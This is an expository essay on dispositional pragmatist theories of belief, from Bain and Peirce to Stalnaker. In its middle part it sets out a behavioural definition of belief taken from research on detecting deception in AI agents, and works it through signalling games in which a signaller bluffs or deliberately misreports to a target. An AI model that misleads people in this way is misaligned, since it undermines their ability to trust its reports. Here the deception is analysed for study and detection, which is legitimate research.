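# Belief as the use of a proposition in choices: dispositional pragmatist accounts

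## Belief as a disposition to act

On dispositional pragmatist accounts, an agent believes a proposition when it is disposed to use that proposition in choosing what to do. Someone who believes that the last train leaves at eleven, for example, watches the clock during dinner and asks for the bill in time. Defenders of these accounts hold that this readiness is the belief itself, whereas most earlier philosophers thought it was an effect of the belief. Hacker's *Of the Ontology of Belief* identifies three main strands in philosophical work on believing over the last two and a half centuries, which treat it as a feeling that goes with an idea, a mental state, or a disposition. Dispositional pragmatist accounts belong to the third strand.

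### An umbrella and some terms

Suppose a woman sees a grey sky and wonders whether to take an umbrella. She is unsure whether it will rain this afternoon. That it will rain this afternoon is a proposition, which is something that can be true or false and that people can believe. Philosophers often model a proposition as the set of possible situations in which it is true. Here, that set contains all the ways the afternoon might go in which rain falls. The letter p stands for any proposition.

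She also faces a decision problem, which is a set of options together with the value that each option would have in each possible situation. With invented numbers for how much she would like each outcome, hers might look like this:

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 7 | 7 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 |

Someone certain of rain would take an umbrella, and someone certain of a dry afternoon would leave it, but people are usually certain of neither. A person's credence in rain, c, is her degree of belief that it will rain, measured from 0 to 1. If taking the umbrella is worth 7 whatever the weather, and leaving it is worth 10 when it stays dry and 0 when it rains, then leaving it is worth 10 × (1 − c) on average. Taking it is therefore the better choice whenever c is above 0.3. With a credence of 0.4 she would take the umbrella even though she thinks a dry afternoon is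 more likely, so carrying it does not prove that she believes it will rain.

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way if certain circumstances arise, whether or not they ever do. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, gives the usual form: if condition C holds, then object O will, or is likely to, enter state S. Salt is soluble even while it sits dry in the jar. Similarly, the woman may be disposed to pick up the umbrella on her way out even if she spends the whole day indoors. Dispositions can also be brief. In *The Dispositional Analysis* (Gifford Archives), one of his Gifford Lectures on belief, the Oxford philosopher H. H. Price pointed out that sealing wax is adhesive only while it is hot, and that a motorist may believe for a second or two that there is water on the road ahead, until he sees that it was a mirage.

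### From Bain to Stalnaker

Alexander Bain set out to replace a view that is easiest to see in Hume. People can imagine whatever they like but cannot believe whatever they like, so Hume looked for something that believing adds to imagining. *Belief* (O'Hear, 1970) explains that he found it in a sentiment or feeling that the will cannot command. But people keep their beliefs even when they have no such feeling. Price had believed since his schooldays that Rome was founded in 753 BC, and hardly ever thought about it. If believing were an experience, he would have lost the belief every time he fell asleep. Price answers on Hume's behalf that a dormant belief is a disposition to have the feeling when the proposition comes to mind. Both sides then accept that people believe things dispositionally, but they still disagree about what a believer is disposed to do or undergo.

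Bain, a Scottish psychologist, tied the disposition to action, writing in 1859 that "belief has no meaning except in reference to our actions". Price, in the Gifford Archives' *Introduction* to the same lectures, credits Bain with the first explicit statement of the dispositional analysis, though he finds slight hints of it in Hume. According to Engel's *Belief as a Disposition to Act* (2005), the American philosopher C. S. Peirce picked up the definition at the Metaphysical Club, a discussion group where Nicholas St. John Green kept urging it on the other members. Peirce later called pragmatism "scarce more than a corollary" of it.

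Peirce refined this idea by defining a habit as what a person would do, which no list of past actions could exhaust. He also saw that not every habit is a belief. Always putting the left leg into one's trousers first is a habit but not a belief, since a man who does this will probably not think of the left leg when he imagines getting dressed. But if he believes that fire is dangerous and imagines a fire breaking out beside him, he also imagines jumping back, and this rehearsal carries over to how he acts in real fires. By 1904 Peirce had brought truth into his definition of a belief, as a habit of acting in ways that will bring the desired results only if the proposition is true.

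Frank Ramsey, working in Cambridge in the 1920s, turned this into something close to a definition, using the example of a chicken that avoids a certain sort of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with them. Avoiding the caterpillars saves the chicken an upset stomach if they are poisonous, but makes it miss a good dinner if they are edible. So avoiding them is useful if, and only if, they are poisonous. Ramsey proposed that any set of actions whose usefulness depends on p in this way might count as a belief that p. The example doesn't require the chicken to have language or to feel convinced.

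But usefulness depends on what the agent wants. In Engel's example, going out without an umbrella is a failure for someone who wants to stay dry and a success for someone who wants to dance in the rain. Engel answers on Ramsey's behalf that the content of a belief is the condition that would guarantee success whatever the agent's goal. He concedes that this works best for general and stable beliefs and poorly for passing beliefs about particular things.

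Ramsey measured credences separately, by looking at bets. Someone ready to stake three units against one that it will not rain tomorrow has a credence of 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75, that it will not rain. Engel insists that this method is not connected to the account of content by success. He imagines being only half confident of finding a good caipirinha at a distant bar and staying at his hotel for that reason. Whether the bar serves one does not affect whether staying in succeeds, so nobody could infer his credence of 0.5 from that success, and the account of content by success covers only full belief.

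Richard Braithwaite, Ramsey's friend and editor, gave the view its best-known formulation in a paper of 1932–33. As O'Hear reports it, "I believe p" means the conjunction of "I entertain p" and "I have a disposition to act as if p were true". To entertain a proposition is to have it in mind without yet accepting or rejecting it. Braithwaite's example was his belief that strawberries give him indigestion. He will refuse strawberries if he needs to protect his health, and accept them if he needs to have indigestion. O'Hear objects that a man may want to stay healthy, believe that strawberries disagree with him, and eat them anyway because he likes them. One can add provisos (the wish for health must be the stronger one, the man must not be bluffing), but it is hard to explain bluffing without mentioning what the bluffer believes, which makes the definition circular.

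Price found a more central circularity in the phrase "as if p were true". It might mean "as someone would who believes p", which is plainly circular, or it might mean that the person's conduct suits the facts if p is a fact. But most people who believe that Vladivostok is a large town behave exactly as they would if it were a tiny village, because its size makes no practical difference to them. The definition could be limited to situations to which p is relevant. Even then, a man who firmly believes that toadstools are poisonous may eat one at breakfast because he has mistaken it for a mushroom. He lacked the belief that toadstools had anything to do with his breakfast, and the definition becomes circular again if it has to require that further belief.

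Price's repair draws on Ramsey's remarks about inference. On this account, to believe p is to have p in one's stock of premises and to be disposed to use it in practical reasoning, which ends in "let me therefore do x". Someone who believes that the afternoon bus will be crowded may arrive early, cycle or look for a lift. No single action identifies the belief, and the premise is always used together with others. Price thought this account was not circular. A sceptic may wonder whether "stock of premises" is just another name for a person's beliefs. The repair succeeds only if we can tell which premises a person uses without already knowing what she believes.

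The American philosopher Robert Stalnaker gave the modern version in 1984, in a passage that Smithies quotes in full in *Belief as a Feeling of Conviction*. Stalnaker defines belief and desire together. An agent desires that p if it is disposed to act in ways that would generally make p true if its beliefs were correct. It believes that p if it is disposed to act in ways that would generally satisfy its desires if p and its other beliefs were true. This accounts for the dancer in the rain, who has the same belief as the person with the umbrella but a different desire. But neither half of the definition can be applied without the other. A person who goes out without an umbrella may expect sunshine and want to stay dry, or may expect rain and want to get wet.

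Ramsey built his decision theory on what is now called the classical belief-action principle, the view that a belief shows itself as a general disposition to act on its content. The disposition is general, so if the woman with the umbrella believes that it will rain, the belief should also guide her when she decides whether to water the garden or hang out the washing. Hoek (2022) disputes this in *Questions in Action*, arguing that choices confront people with questions, so how a belief guides a choice depends on which question the belief answers as well as on its content.

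### What the label covers

A philosopher who calls belief a disposition to act may be making up to three claims, and an argument for one of them often does not support the others.

The least controversial claim is that belief is a disposition, and Price's example of the founding of Rome supports that much. Some people dislike a consequence of this claim. Price reasoned that, since a disposition is not open to inspection, a person would have to learn what she believes much as others learn it, by generalising from her behaviour.

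Holding that the disposition concerns action above all is a further step. Price believed, on the word of geologists, that a land bridge once joined Britain to the Continent, but he had never had occasion to act on this belief. The action theorist can reply that he would have acted on it had he been a palaeontologist looking for fossils off Dover. This reply preserves the definition but does not explain how Price could be so sure that he held the belief, with no conduct to go on. In 1898 Peirce made the more drastic claim that belief, as readiness to act, has no place in pure science, where the propositions a scientist accepts are at most provisional opinions. On Engel's reading, though, Peirce is hardly a pure action theorist, because the "effects" by which he identified a belief are mainly further beliefs. Price makes a similar point in another of his lectures in the Gifford Archives, where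 he says that someone who believes p wants to know what else to think as well as what to do.

The most specific claim is that the agent must use the proposition in choosing. Conduct can fit a proposition by luck. Price observes that for many ages people ate as if a diet rich in vitamins were good for them, before anyone had the concept of a vitamin. The proposition about vitamins played no part in their choice of food. Dispositional pragmatist accounts, as understood here, include this claim along with the other two.

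### Endorsement, conviction and stored representations

The view that belief is a disposition to act contrasts most sharply with what Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, calls intellectualism, the view that sincerely endorsing a proposition is enough, or nearly enough, for believing it. One example is Saul Kripke's disquotational principle, according to which a normal English speaker who, on reflection, sincerely assents to "p" believes that p. Schwitzgebel contrasts intellectualism with views he calls "pragmatist", on which fully believing a proposition also requires living accordingly.

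Schwitzgebel's test case is Daniel, a graduate student who says with passion and complete confidence that low-wage workers deserve as much respect as well-paid professionals. He tips generously and argues the point with his right-wing uncle. But he also defers to doctors and engineers without thinking, and condescends to the man clearing tables while telling him how valuable his work is. He would hardly notice a well-dressed customer interrupting a shabby one in a shop, but would find the reverse rude. An intellectualist would say that Daniel believes what he says, and that habit, association or emotion explains the behavior that conflicts with it. Schwitzgebel thinks Daniel is somewhere between believing it and not believing it.

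One of Price's examples helps the intellectualist. A man who knows that coal gas explodes may smell gas, panic and strike a match, and it would be silly to conclude that he never believed it. But panic explains a single lapse, while Daniel's condescension is stable and appears in many kinds of situations, so it is much harder to dismiss as interference with an otherwise intact belief. Schwitzgebel argues that where the facts don't settle whether someone has a belief, philosophers should choose the concept of belief that directs attention to how people live. This argument will not persuade anyone who thinks there is a plain fact about what Daniel believes.

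Schwitzgebel's pragmatism covers more than choice. In his 2002 account, to believe something is to match, closely enough, a dispositional stereotype, the cluster of dispositions that people tend to associate with that belief. The stereotype for believing that there is beer in the fridge includes dispositions to go to the fridge when one wants a beer, to offer one to a thirsty guest, to feel surprised if the fridge turns out to be empty, and to conclude that there is beer in the house. So feelings and thoughts count alongside behaviour, and no single disposition is necessary or sufficient. The account also excuses some failures to match the stereotype. Joe may keep quiet about his beer because he is stingy, in which case his silence is no evidence that he doubts it is there.

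Smithies instead defends a descendant of Hume's theory, on which to believe that p is to feel convinced that p, or to be disposed to feel so. He can therefore agree that many beliefs are dispositions but deny that action is essential to them. His main argument is that we can conceive of a madman whose beliefs have all the wrong causes and effects, and that any theory that defines belief by its normal role must either deny that he has beliefs or explain them by what goes on in other people. Engel finds it incredible that someone could have a belief that made no difference to her psychology. That doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to the madman, whose convictions make plenty of difference to his psychology, all of it irrational. Smithies's argument is only as strong as our confidence that those convictions would still be beliefs.

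In *The Nature of Believing*, Hunter describes as standard, but rejects, the view that a belief is a representation of the world that is stored in the mind and has causal powers. A dispositionalist can accept that such representations exist and help to produce behaviour, but denies that believing consists in having one. Schwitzgebel adds that a representation seems to be either present or absent, whereas people learn and forget gradually and half deceive themselves.

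How much the dispositional pragmatist account demands depends on what "using" a proposition means. If it means reasoning from a premise, as it does for Price, then Ramsey's chicken probably believes nothing about caterpillars. On a less demanding reading, use depends only on how an agent's choices would vary with what it observed. One exact version of the account states this in two conditions, one about what the agent would choose after observing that p is true and the other about what it would choose after observing that p is false. These conditions differ from Braithwaite's two clauses. His first clause concerns having the proposition in mind and doesn't mention choice, and neither clause covers what the agent would do on finding that p is false.

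## The two conditions for believing a proposition in a decision

The exact version of the account comes from research on deception in artificial agents, where a definition of belief that refers only to behaviour is useful. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, count an agent as believing a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the proposition is false. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, repeat these conditions almost word for word and credit them to *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Everitt, 2023).

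Write a for the choice that an agent actually makes in some decision, a(p) for the choice it would make there after observing that p is true, and a(not-p) for the choice it would make there after observing that p is false. The agent acts as though p when a = a(p), and it responds to p when a differs from a(not-p). It believes p, in that decision, when both of these hold:

a = a(p) and a ≠ a(not-p)

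Take the woman under the grey sky again, and suppose that she picks up the umbrella. She can't literally observe an afternoon that hasn't happened yet, but she could hear a forecast that she knows to be infallible. If it promised rain she would take the umbrella, and if it promised a dry afternoon she would leave it at home. So, in deciding about the umbrella, she believes that it will rain. (She would meet both conditions even with a credence of 0.4.)

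### The five possible cases

Three choices can match or differ in exactly five ways. The table gives the verdict for each, with rain as the proposition p.

| How the choices compare | Verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a = a(p), and a(not-p) differs | Belief that p | She takes the umbrella, and would leave it only if she observed that it will stay dry |
| a = a(not-p), and a(p) differs | Disbelief, that is, belief that not-p | She leaves the umbrella, and would take it only if she observed that it will rain |
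| All three differ | Neither | She wears a hooded jacket, but would take the umbrella if sure of rain and nothing if sure of a dry day |
| All three are the same | Undetermined | She takes her keys, and would do so in any weather |
| a(p) = a(not-p), and a differs from both | Undetermined | She stays at home, though she would go out whichever forecast she heard |

Suppose the jacket is worth 5 to her in the rain and 9 on a dry day, while the umbrella is still worth 7 in any weather and going without either is worth 0 in the rain and 10 on a dry day. With a credence of 0.4 in rain, the jacket is worth 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 9 = 7.4 on average, against 7 for the umbrella and 6 for nothing, so she wears the jacket. But if she were sure of rain she would prefer the umbrella (7 against 5), and if she were sure of a dry day she would take nothing (10 against 9). She is hedging, and under the conditions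 she rightly has neither belief. Oddly, with the same credence but no jacket available, she would have taken the umbrella and so believed that it would rain. Whether she has the belief therefore depends on her options as well as on what she thinks about the weather.

The last row should be rare. If going out is better for her both given rain and given no rain, then it is better on average whatever her credence in rain. Leaving ties aside, an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected value can't be in that row. People can, either because they reason badly or because they dislike choosing before they know whether it will rain.

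When an agent would act the same way whether it observed p or not-p, Starace and colleagues say that its belief about p is "unidentifiable from its behavior". This wording suggests that the agent may well have a belief that the choice doesn't reveal. Someone who thinks believing p is just using p in choices would have to make the stronger claim that the agent has no belief about p in this decision. The formal conditions are compatible with both readings, and "undetermined" in the table is meant to cover both.

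### A game in which the target is wrong

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its type and either defends or retreats. A second player, the target of the signal, sees this action but not the signaller's type, and then decides whether to attack. The target gets 1 if it attacks a weak signaller or leaves a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The signaller gets 2 if the target doesn't attack, plus 1 if it does what its type prefers, which is to defend if strong and retreat if weak.

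Suppose that the target's policy is to attack if, and only if, the signaller retreats. The signaller's payoffs are then:

| | Defends (no attack follows) | Retreats (an attack follows) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong signaller | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Weak signaller | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

Both types do better by defending, so the signaller always defends. A weak signaller would rather retreat, other things being equal, but it gives up 1 to gain 2.

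Both types of signaller defend, so seeing a defence leaves the target's probability that the signaller is strong at 0.9. The target's expected payoff is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 if it leaves the signaller alone and only 0.1 if it attacks, so it doesn't attack. Its plan to attack after a retreat doesn't lower its payoff, because the signaller never retreats. Neither player can gain by changing only its own policy, so the two policies form a Nash equilibrium.

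Suppose the signaller is weak, and let p be the proposition that it is strong. The target sees a defence and doesn't attack, so a is "don't attack". If the target had observed that the signaller was strong, not attacking would have been worth 1 and attacking 0, so a(p) is also "don't attack". If it had observed that the signaller was weak, attacking would have been worth 1 and not attacking 0, so a(not-p) is "attack". Since a = a(p) and a ≠ a(not-p), the target falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

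The same calculation applies when the signaller is strong, but then the belief is true. So the target holds this belief in every round and is wrong in about one round in ten. It hasn't made a mistake in reasoning, because no other policy would serve it better against a signaller who always defends.

The reference to observing in the formal conditions matters here. In their main text, Starace and colleagues instead describe the test as whether an agent acts differently when the proposition is true than when it is false. On that looser wording, the target would have no belief about the signaller's type, because it can't tell weak signallers from strong ones and so holds back from both.

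The result for the signaller, which observes its own type but defends either way, is harder to accept. Because a(strong) and a(weak) are both "defend", the two conditions imply that it believes neither that it is strong nor that it is weak. (Sahbane and colleagues note that it doesn't believe it is weak. Their test for deception requires that the signaller not believe it is strong, but on these policies it lacks both beliefs.) Most people would say that a weak army that bluffs knows it is weak. A defender of the account can correctly answer that the knowledge plays no part in this choice, but then "believes in this decision" means something narrower than "believes".

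In their other game, a number is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. A signaller that knows the number sends a report to the target, which then bets on what the number is. In nine rounds out of ten, the signaller gains when the target bets correctly. In the remaining tenth, it gains more if the target bets on the next number up (with 0 following 2), so it reports that number instead. The target can't tell the two kinds of round apart and does best to trust every report.

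Suppose the report is 1 and the target bets on 1. If it had observed that the number was not 1, it would have realised that this was one of the misleading rounds and bet on 0. It therefore believes that the number is 1. It also believes that the signaller is being honest, because it would still have bet on 1 after observing that the signaller was honest, and would have switched to 0 after observing that the signaller was not. The target can thus hold beliefs about both the number and the signaller in making a single bet, without having to put either belief into words.

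### Why neither condition is enough alone

Without the requirement to respond to p, believing p would just be acting as though p. The target in the war game holds back, and it would also have held back after observing that Vladivostok is a large town, so it would count as believing that Vladivostok is a large town. It would also count as believing that Vladivostok is a tiny village, because it would have held back after observing that too. Every proposition irrelevant to the choice would count as believed, along with its negation. This was Price's difficulty with the phrase "as if p were true". The requirement to respond removes this difficulty without a separate judgment of relevance, because p is relevant to a choice if observing p and observing not-p would lead to different choices.

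Without the requirement to act as though p, the woman in the jacket would count as believing both that it will rain and that it won't. She would have chosen differently after observing that it will rain, and also after observing that it will stay dry, so she responds to both propositions.

If an agent maximises expected value, has only two options and faces no ties, the requirement to respond implies the requirement to act as though p. Suppose the agent would choose differently after observing not-p. If it would also choose differently after observing p, it would switch to the same alternative in both cases, because there is only one. But then that alternative would be better given p and better given not-p, so the agent would have chosen it in the first place. This is why the requirement to act as though p looks redundant in the war game, though it starts to matter once an agent can hedge.

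The conditions don't require an agent to reason from p as a premise. Ramsey's chicken can therefore meet them, provided something counts as its observing that a caterpillar is poisonous or edible. If the chicken would avoid the caterpillar on observing that it is poisonous and eat it on observing that it is edible, and it does avoid it, then it believes that the caterpillar is poisonous.

### No belief in both p and not-p

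An agent that makes a definite choice can't believe both p and not-p in the same decision. Starace and colleagues also credit this result to Ward and his co-authors.

An agent cannot believe both p and not-p in the same decision. If it believes p, it responds to p, so a ≠ a(not-p). If it also believes not-p, it acts as though not-p, so a = a(not-p), which is a contradiction.

This holds however irrational the agent may be. The proof doesn't assume that the agent maximises anything or that its credences add up to 1. It does assume that there is one choice a, and one thing the agent would do after observing not-p. If a(not-p) meant different things in the tests for belief in p and belief in not-p, the contradiction would disappear. The proof also doesn't rule out conflicting beliefs in separate decisions, since each decision has its own a.

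It also follows that an agent can't be wrong about what it has directly observed, as Starace and colleagues note. Suppose p is false and the agent has observed this. Its actual choice a is then a(not-p), the choice it makes after observing not-p, so it doesn't believe p.

The result applies only to a proposition and its negation. Suppose a ball is hidden under one of three cups, A, B or C, with equal probability. A player may name a cup, winning 10 if she is right and nothing if she is wrong, or decline to guess and receive 6. Naming a cup is worth 10/3 on average, so she declines. If she observed that the ball is not under A, naming B or C would be worth 5 on average, and she would still decline. If she observed that it is under A, she would name A and win 10. She therefore believes that the ball is not under A. The same calculation applies to B and C, so she believes of each cup that the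 ball is not under it, although she knows that it is under one of them.

So a sensible player can, in one decision, hold three beliefs that can't all be true. She also believes "not A" and believes "not B" but disbelieves "neither A nor B", which means that the ball is under C. Anyone who thinks rational beliefs must fit together as a whole will have to add something to the two conditions or interpret them as a theory of some weaker attitude. The combination is harmless for her choice, at least. She declines to guess because she doesn't know where the ball is.

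### What "had it observed" means

A policy specifies what an agent does for each thing it might observe. In the war game, the target sees only "defend" or "retreat", so its policy has no entry for "strong" or "weak". We therefore can't read a(strong) off the target's actual policy, and the definition depends on what the target would do with a kind of information it never gets.

In a causal diagram, an arrow into a decision means that the agent knows the value of the variable at the other end when it decides. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Neptune. Astronomers had inferred its existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but nobody had seen it until Johann Galle turned a telescope on it in September 1846. The paper treats his use of the telescope as adding an arrow into his decision. To find a(p),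 one adds an arrow from p to the agent's decision and asks what the agent would then do.

But applying the conditions requires specifying how the agent would adapt. Friedl and colleagues do this by defining an agent as a rule that returns a policy for any change in the environment, rather than as a single policy. Sahbane and colleagues work out the target's choices by assuming it would pick the option with the highest payoff. This assumption is reasonable for a player in a designed game but much riskier for a person or an animal. For people and animals, a(p) should be found by experiment, by giving the agent the information. Two agents with the same current policy might still adapt differently, and then they could have different beliefs under the conditions.

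#### Extra information

People usually learn more from an observation than whether a proposition is true. If the woman looks outside and sees rain, she also sees how heavy it is, and a downpour might keep her at home when a drizzle would not. For a(p) to be about rain, she must learn only that it is raining. The formal models stipulate that the added arrow transmits whether p is true and that the agent updates on that alone.

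The definition should allow inferences the agent can draw from p together with what it already knows, because they are how p bears on the choice. It should exclude only information that comes solely from how the agent learned p. When the target in the betting game learns that the number is not 1, for example, it concludes that the signaller has misled it, and it switches to 0 partly because of this conclusion. The definition should allow that inference.

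Some propositions could be true even though the agent couldn't observe that they are. Suppose a shopkeeper's partner is stealing from him and the shopkeeper will never have any evidence of it. The shopkeeper might even suspect that this is true, but he couldn't observe that it is, because the observation would be evidence. A related problem arises when an agent has no concept of what it is supposed to observe, like the people in Price's example who had a good diet before anyone had heard of vitamins. It is unclear whether they meet the conditions, because there is no settled answer about what they would have done after observing a fact they couldn't understand.

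The agent must also take the observation at face value. Friedl and colleagues describe a weather reporter that learns that the wind gauge at its station has jammed and now always shows "no wind". A capable reporter stops relying on the gauge and estimates the wind from its other instruments, so we can't infer from its reaction to a "no wind" reading how it would react to observing that there is no wind.

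*Beyond the Spell* (2024), a logical analysis of misdirection in magic tricks, goes further and separates observing from believing altogether. It rejects the principle that agents can't have false beliefs about their own observations, because that principle would make misdirection impossible. A spectator may have a coin in full view and fail to register it. If an agent could observe that p without registering it, a(p) might equal a, and the two conditions would depend on her attention instead of her belief. So "observed" has to mean something like "observed and accepted", which is close to "believed", a point discussed below.

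#### The other players

In a game, it also matters whether the other players know about the observation. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes changes that players learn of before they settle on their policies from unexpected changes that come afterwards. In one example, a firm's automated hiring system sees whether a worker went to university but not whether the worker is hard-working. If a lottery decides who goes, and the firm knows this, attendance no longer indicates whether the worker is hard-working, and the firm does best to offer everyone a job. If someone secretly forces the worker to go, the firm treats attendance as it did before.

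In the war game, the target counts as having the same belief whether or not the signaller adapts to being observed. A signaller that knew the target could see its type would stop bluffing and do what its type prefers, but the target would still attack the weak and spare the strong. The result changes if a weak signaller, on learning that its weakness was visible, would call in an ally and make any attack pointless. Then, if the signaller adapts, the target holds back whether it observes "weak" or "strong", and its belief becomes undetermined. If the signaller doesn't adapt, the target attacks after observing "weak", and it believes "strong", as in the original game.

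It seems clear that the other players' policies should stay fixed, because the target's state of mind on the day shouldn't depend on what the signaller would have done if it had found out about a leak that never happened. But the target must be free to adapt, or the observation would make no difference. The definition therefore requires a change that only the target sees. Hammond and colleagues' distinction between queries treats all the players alike, but *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends it so that each agent chooses its policy based on the changes it can see, as the observation requires.

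A game may also have several equilibria, so a question about what would happen may have several answers, as Hammond and colleagues stress. The war game has a second equilibrium in which both types always retreat and the target attacks only a signaller that defends. Neither player can gain by being the only one to depart from it, though it looks perverse. The target still holds back in every round and still believes "strong". If different equilibria would give different verdicts, one has to specify which one the agents are playing before asking what anyone believes.

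#### Random choices

So far *a* has been a single, definite choice. Mishra and colleagues call a rule for choosing pure if it gives each option a probability of either 0 or 1, and fully stochastic if it gives every option a nonzero probability. If the rule is fully stochastic, it isn't obvious what *a* is.

Suppose we compare the acts that occur while holding the agent's luck fixed, so that the same coin lands the same way in all three situations. The acts can still differ in a way that has nothing to do with p, because the agent may use its coin differently after an observation. For example, it might attack on heads now but on tails after observing p. The chance of an attack is then one half both times, but the acts always differ.

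A better test is whether the agent's probability of choosing each option is the same as it would be after observing p. But requiring exact sameness is too strict. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024), agents are Boltzmann-rational, meaning they choose better options more often but don't always choose the best. In the usual form of this model, the probability of an option is proportional to e^(k × value), where a larger k means less noise. Suppose the target in the war game has k = 5. Holding back is worth 0.9 to it and attacking 0.1, so it attacks with probability 1/(1 + e⁴), or about 1.8 per cent. That probability would be about 0.7 per cent after observing "strong" and about 99.3 per cent after observing "weak".

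This target acts as though the signaller is strong by any sensible standard, but it fails the test of exact equality because 1.8 does not equal 0.7. The natural repair is to allow a small margin. The agent then acts as though p if its probabilities are within the margin of those it would have after observing p, and responds to p if they are outside the margin of those it would have after observing not-p. The consistency proof still holds, since no behaviour can be both within the margin of what the agent would do after observing not-p and outside it. But someone has to choose the margin, and whether an agent with intermediate probabilities believes p may depend on that choice.

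### Holding desires fixed

The oldest objection to defining belief by action is that what people do depends on what they want as well as on what they believe. The philosophers most closely associated with this objection are Chisholm (1957), in *Perceiving*, and Peter Geach, whom Place (1999) lists among the critics of Gilbert Ryle's dispositional account of the mind. Stalnaker added desire to the definition, but this leaves belief and desire each explained in terms of the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this problem "the intentional circle" and lists it among the difficulties for behaviourism.

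One response is to include desires among the circumstances in which the disposition shows itself. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes such a definition from the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus, who wrote in 1990 that a believer x is disposed to act as if a state of affairs obtains under circumstances "including x's desires and needs". The two conditions make this idea more precise by comparing an agent's choice with two other choices the same agent would make with the same desires but different information. They therefore don't require a general description of what people who believe it is raining do.

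Suppose the person who wants to dance in the rain would leave her umbrella at home if she observed rain, and would carry it as a sunshade if she observed a dry, bright day. If she goes out without it, her choice matches what she would do after observing rain and differs from what she would do after observing no rain, so she believes that it will rain. Someone who wants to stay dry and goes out without an umbrella believes that it will not rain. The conditions distinguish the two people's beliefs, even though they act the same way, without mentioning what either of them wants.

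The two conditions also handle Price's example of a man who eats a toadstool by mistake. He would have eaten the same breakfast after observing that toadstools are poisonous or after observing that they aren't, because he didn't think there was a toadstool on his plate. His belief about whether toadstools are poisonous is therefore undetermined in that decision. The conditions don't need a clause about his other beliefs, because those beliefs and his desires affect all three choices, the actual one and the two hypothetical ones, in the same way.

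All this assumes that desires stay the same when information changes, and sometimes they don't. A guest enjoying a stew might lose his appetite on learning that it is horse. He may have wanted all along not to eat horse, in which case his reaction reveals an existing desire and the conditions apply. Or the news may have changed his desires, in which case his having eaten until then is poor evidence that he believed the stew was something else. Telling these cases apart requires independent evidence of what he wants.

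An outside observer needs to know something about the agent's desires even more often. Someone who sees only the umbrella, and can't try out different forecasts on its owner, has to work out a(p) and a(not-p) from assumptions about her desires. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* says explicitly that the agents in its model have beliefs and goals in so far as their actions are approximately rational ways of pursuing those goals given those beliefs. In the war game, the rules specify the payoffs, so the observer already knows them. An observer who can run experiments can give the agent the information and watch what the agent does, without knowing the agent's desires, as long as those desires don't change.

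A determined follower of Chisholm would instead object to the word "observed". Observing that it will rain already involves being in a state with a content. If the observer must also accept the observation, as the example of the spectator at the magic show suggests, then the definition explains belief in terms of something very like coming to believe. This objection is fair if the aim is to reduce belief to bodily movements. It has less force for a player in a game, because the content of the player's observation depends on where the added arrow starts, and the rules of the game settle that. People have no such diagram, so one has to judge whether they have accepted what they observed, usually by seeing whether they act on it.

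## Belief, acceptance and acting on a risk

Suppose a woman owns a house worth 200,000. She thinks it has a 1 per cent chance of burning down this year, and full cover against fire costs 1,500. Going without cover would cost her 200,000 × 0.01 = 2,000 on average, so she buys it. (Insurers usually charge more than the average loss, but this one has set its price too low.)

Let p be the proposition that the house will burn down this year. If she had observed that p is true, she would have bought the cover, because losing 1,500 is better than losing 200,000. If she had observed that p is false, she would not have bought it. So she acts as though p and responds to p, and the two conditions imply that she believes her house will burn down, even though her credence in p is 0.01.

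The woman with the umbrella met the conditions for belief with a credence of 0.4, which a defender of the account might accept. It is much harder to accept that a credence of 0.01 is enough, as it is for the owner, who buys cover whenever her credence in a fire is above 1,500/200,000, or 0.0075. In general, if cover costs k and the loss would be L, she buys it whenever her credence is above k/L, and this threshold can be as close to zero as we like if the policy is cheap enough. So for any credence above zero, there is some decision in which it is enough for belief.

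Fogal, in *Reasons and Belief*, points out that "believe" often expresses no more than a best guess. Someone can truly say that Peter believes the Bucks will win the championship when Peter only thinks they are likelier to win than any other team. Even in this loose sense, the owner does not believe that her house will be gone by the end of the year, because her best guess is that it will still be standing.

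### Adding more decisions

One reply is that a single purchase is not enough to determine what the owner believes. Someone who believed that her house was about to burn down would also move her valuables out, and the owner doesn't. Suppose they are worth 20,000, the policy doesn't cover them, and storing them elsewhere costs 500. She leaves them in the house because that costs her only 20,000 × 0.01 = 200 on average. She would have moved them if she had observed that the house will burn, but not if she had observed that it won't. In this decision, she therefore believes that the house will not burn. If believing p requires meeting the two conditions in both decisions, she doesn't believe that it will burn.

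That is the right verdict, but it depends on the price of storage. At 150 she would have moved her valuables too, and on the wider test she would again have counted as believing that the house will burn. She buys the insurance if her credence in a fire is above 0.0075, and when storage costs 500 she moves her valuables if it is above 500/20,000 = 0.025. To believe across both decisions that the house will burn, she therefore needs a credence above 0.025, and to believe that it won't, she needs one below 0.0075. Her actual credence is between the two, so she has neither belief. But most people in her position would say they believe that their house will survive the year.

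Adding decisions to the test can only make both beliefs harder to have. If the test covered every possible decision, an owner who maximises expected value would have to be certain to pass, because some bet would always separate a credence of 0.9999 from one of 1. So a defender of this reply has to say which decisions count. It would be circular to choose the ones in which a believer behaves differently from someone who is merely careful.

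### Acceptance

A defender might instead concede that the owner doesn't believe p and say that she accepts it, that is, takes it for granted for some purpose. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that beliefs are not the only cognitive attitudes that guide practical reasoning. Practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a proposition in one context but not in another, even when it is relevant in both.

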